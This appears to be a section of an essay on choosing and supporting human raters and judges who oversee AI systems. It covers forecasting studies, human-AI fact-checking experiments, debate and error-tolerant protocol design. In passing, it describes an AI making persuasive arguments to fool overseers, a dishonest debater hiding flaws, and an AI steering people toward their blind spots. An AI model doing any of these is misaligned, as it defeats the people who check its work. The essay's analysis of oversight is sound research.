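Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied what distinguished the better forecasters among 743 people who took part in both years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.23 with scores on a test of fluid intelligence, 0.18 and 0.20 with scores on two current affairs quizzes, and only 0.10 with actively open-minded thinking. In a later chapter, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) add that better forecasters also had a greater need for cognition. The volunteers scored about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so the correlations might be higher among more varied applicants. However, the correlation between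 intelligence and accuracy fell with experience, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

The researchers also calculated how well several variables together predicted accuracy.

| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Traits (intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness) | 0.31 |
| Working conditions (course, team) | 0.34 |
| Behavior (how often they updated, how long they deliberated) | 0.54 |
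| All of these | 0.64 |

By the formula from the previous section, hiring the top fifth of applicants on traits would improve accuracy by 0.31 × 1.40, or 0.43 standard deviations. Teamwork had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy. If half the sample worked in teams, team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. The course had a correlation of 0.17, which on the same assumption is a gain of about 0.34 standard deviations. So teamwork added more than selecting on traits would have, the course added nearly as much as selection, and neither required rejecting applicants.

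Selecting on past forecasts would do better than either. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, the top fifth of forecasters in one year would be 0.91 standard deviations above average in the next. Good forecasters could also be identified in less than a year. Mellers and colleagues compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 of them on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. These results favor testing candidates on the work itself, as a planted-error test does.

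### What carries over to judging AI

People who forecast well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, which is encouraging for Irving and Askell's hope that judging ability might transfer between subjects. But all of these questions were forecasts that could eventually be checked against what happened, and volunteers saw their scores and rankings throughout. An overseer of a very capable system may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

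Overseeing an AI also differs from forecasting world events because the AI may have learned to make its arguments convincing. Someone who is good at weighing news reports may be easy to fool with such arguments.

Updating forecasts frequently was the best single predictor of accuracy, largely because people who returned to a question could use later news. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast, frequent updaters lost their advantage. Frequent updating has no clear equivalent in oversight. A rater who reads an answer once and gives a verdict is like someone making a first forecast.

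Some of the course probably carries over to oversight. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and an overseer can start from how often the system gets similar questions wrong. It also warned against overconfidence and confirmation bias, but warnings may not be enough when the advice is persuasive. Planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Feedback looks more promising. Programmers fixed more silent defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

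Teams seem to have gained from hearing each other's reasons. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts did better than those who worked alone without seeing it, but worse than those in teams. The teams had also been trained in how to work together, so discussion may not explain all of their advantage. When raters discuss a case, one person can talk the others into a mistake. A developer could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by recording each rater's verdict before they talk.

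### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways of helping raters on a real oversight task. The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's replies to real users were factually accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence to produce the answer key.

The Google DeepMind researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each sentence, it searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

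The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters, recruited online without any test of fact-checking ability, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote. By either figure, replacing the AI's verdicts with the raters' would have lowered accuracy.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI achieved alone, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences.

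The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, so it doesn't catch confident errors. The AI made about 125 of those on the sentences it kept.

### Evidence without conclusions

Next, the researchers tried nine ways of showing raters the AI's work, each with a separate group of about 72 people. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

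| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone also helped when the AI was right, but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. No other form of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

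We can calculate d′ from the table by treating each rating as agreement or disagreement with the AI's verdict, whether or not the rater saw that verdict. The result is 0.85 without help, 1.18 with the evidence and about 0.95 with everything. So the evidence made people better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, while adding the conclusions mostly made them agree with it more often.

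To see what a majority vote could add, the researchers reran the evidence-only version with more raters. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, while majorities were right on 84.5%. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because earlier participants could join this run. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time with unaided majority votes on the low-confidence sentences, so practice alone may account for about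 half of what the evidence had seemed to add.

The researchers compared rounds, not the same individuals over time. If better raters were more likely to return, some of the "practice effect" was selection. A bonus for accuracy didn't significantly raise the raters' overall accuracy or stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts. Shaw and Nave's bonus appeared to work, but they combined it with feedback after every puzzle.

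### The best rater depends on the job

These results complicate selection, because the person who does best across all the sentences may not do best on the ones people have to judge. Suppose two raters, Farah and Gus, work with this AI.

| | Accuracy on the 1,638 confident sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy of the AI and rater combined |
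|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 90% | 60% | 86% | 87.6% |
| Gus | 80% | 75% | 79% | 89.8% |

Farah would score six points higher than Gus on an ordinary test. But if the AI handles the sentences it is confident about, Farah adds nothing to the AI's 87.7%, and Gus adds two points. A developer who plans to divide the work this way should test candidates on the cases that will reach them.

The kind of help the AI gives also affects whom the developer should select. If raters will see the AI's verdict, the developer needs people who can resist a wrong one. If they will see only quotations, the developer needs people who can tell whether a quotation supports a claim. Someone who is good at finding evidence loses part of their advantage when the AI finds it for everyone.

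Jain and colleagues didn't report how much individual raters differed with and without help. Their averages suggest that evidence can narrow differences, since it brought less practiced raters to 73.3%, close to the 74.1% that the more practiced pool later reached unaided. If good tools bring weak raters closer to strong ones, employers gain less by selecting strong raters.

### How much a vote can fix

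A majority vote raised accuracy on the low-confidence sentences by nine points in the evidence-only run, which is more than selection is likely to achieve. But voting is expensive, because the developer pays several people for every verdict and pays for a selection test only once per rater.

Voting also has a limit. If five raters each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right 90% of the time. In the first round, an average of 5.5 raters judged each sentence, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Some sentences were evidently hard for nearly everyone. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found a similar limit in geopolitical forecasts, where simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the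 forecasters.

The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasters' odds, giving more weight to those who had been accurate or put in more effort, and then pushed the resulting probability toward 0 or 1. Suppose three forecasters each call an event 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3. If each has different evidence, the group knows more than any member does, and 70% is too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, would give 49 to 9, or 84%. The project used past forecasts to estimate how far to push.

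A developer could do the same with raters' confidence, but would need an answer key to know how far to push it. Pushing it would also make any mistake the raters share look more certain.

### Human judges in debates

Debate also helps the judge, because an opponent points out what is wrong with each answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes experiments in which judges answered questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they couldn't read. The debaters had read the story and could show verified quotations from it. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, who was equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

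In the first of these studies, the debaters were people, including about half of New York University's debate team. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and better calibrated. In early 2024, Khan, Valentine, Hughes and colleagues found the same advantage when AI systems argued and people judged. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which must happen if debate is to work with stronger systems.

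These results all came from one reading task, where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. When Google DeepMind tried debate on other tasks, with weaker language models as judges, it didn't get positive results on questions without a text to quote. Jain and colleagues included a simple debate among their nine forms of help, with one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Raters were right 64.9% of the time with the debate and 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't follow wrong verdicts more often, but they may have ignored the arguments. The AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and the raters had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help.

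Michael's account doesn't cover how much judges differed from each other, but under signal detection theory, debate should narrow some differences and widen others. In a consultancy, a judge who believes 90% of consultants regardless of what they argue is right 90% of the time when the consultant is honest and 10% of the time otherwise, an average of 50%. This is realistic, since the AI judge in Khan's study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a debate, the judge can't believe both sides, so general gullibility matters less.

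The table gives the predicted accuracy of four invented judges if they assess the two sides' arguments independently and as well as they would assess a lone consultant's. Under these assumptions, their accuracy in a debate is the share of the standard bell curve below d′ ÷ √2.

| Judge | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 1, too trusting | 62% | 76% |
| d′ of 1, balanced | 69% | 76% |
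| d′ of 0.5, balanced | 60% | 64% |
| d′ of 1.5, balanced | 77% | 86% |

Debate removes the gap between the trusting judge and the balanced judge with the same d′, but the gap between the two judges with different d′ grows from 17 points to 22. This agrees with Irving and Askell's description of debate as an amplifier, and the larger gap would make selecting judges for discrimination more valuable. To test this prediction, researchers would have to give the same judges enough debates and consultancies to score each person on both.

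### Designing around human error

Another response to weak judges is to design a method that tolerates their mistakes rather than try to fix them. UK AISI's Alignment Team sets this as an open problem for AI debate in its 2025 research agenda. People may be consistently wrong about certain topics, or an AI may find arguments that reliably fool them. If the developer doesn't know where those weaknesses are, better recruitment and training may not remove them. Debate also has problems that no judge could solve. A dishonest debater, for example, may be able to build an argument so tangled that an honest one can't find the flaw in any practical amount of time.

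A comment under the agenda sketches the idea. The designer assumes that people are wrong on some small share of questions, and that nobody knows which, instead of assuming that human errors are random. The method then checks whether errors on that share could have changed the final answer. If so, it reports uncertainty.

In a simplified example, a method breaks a large question into 1,000 small ones for people to answer and goes with the majority. The designer assumes that people get at most 1% of them, or ten, wrong. Ten errors can't reverse a result of 700 to 300, even if an AI chose which questions people got wrong. They could reverse a result of 505 to 495, so the method should give no answer in that case. If the conclusion instead depended on a chain of 1,000 steps all being right, a single error could overturn it.

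This approach would let a developer use imperfect judges safely, but it would leave some questions unanswered. Even with a perfect design, better judges would let developers answer more questions. If better judges lowered the maximum error rate from 1% to 0.3%, at most three of the 1,000 answers could be wrong, and the method could accept the result of 505 to 495.

The error rate also applies only to a particular mix of questions. People who are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions may be wrong on half of those that a capable AI picks to exploit them. The agenda therefore requires a protocol that stops the AI from steering people toward the questions they get wrong. According to the comment, the approach still requires "some big assumption about humans", though a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased. A developer can estimate the error rate by testing people on questions with known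 answers, but would have to assume the rate is the same on questions nobody can check.
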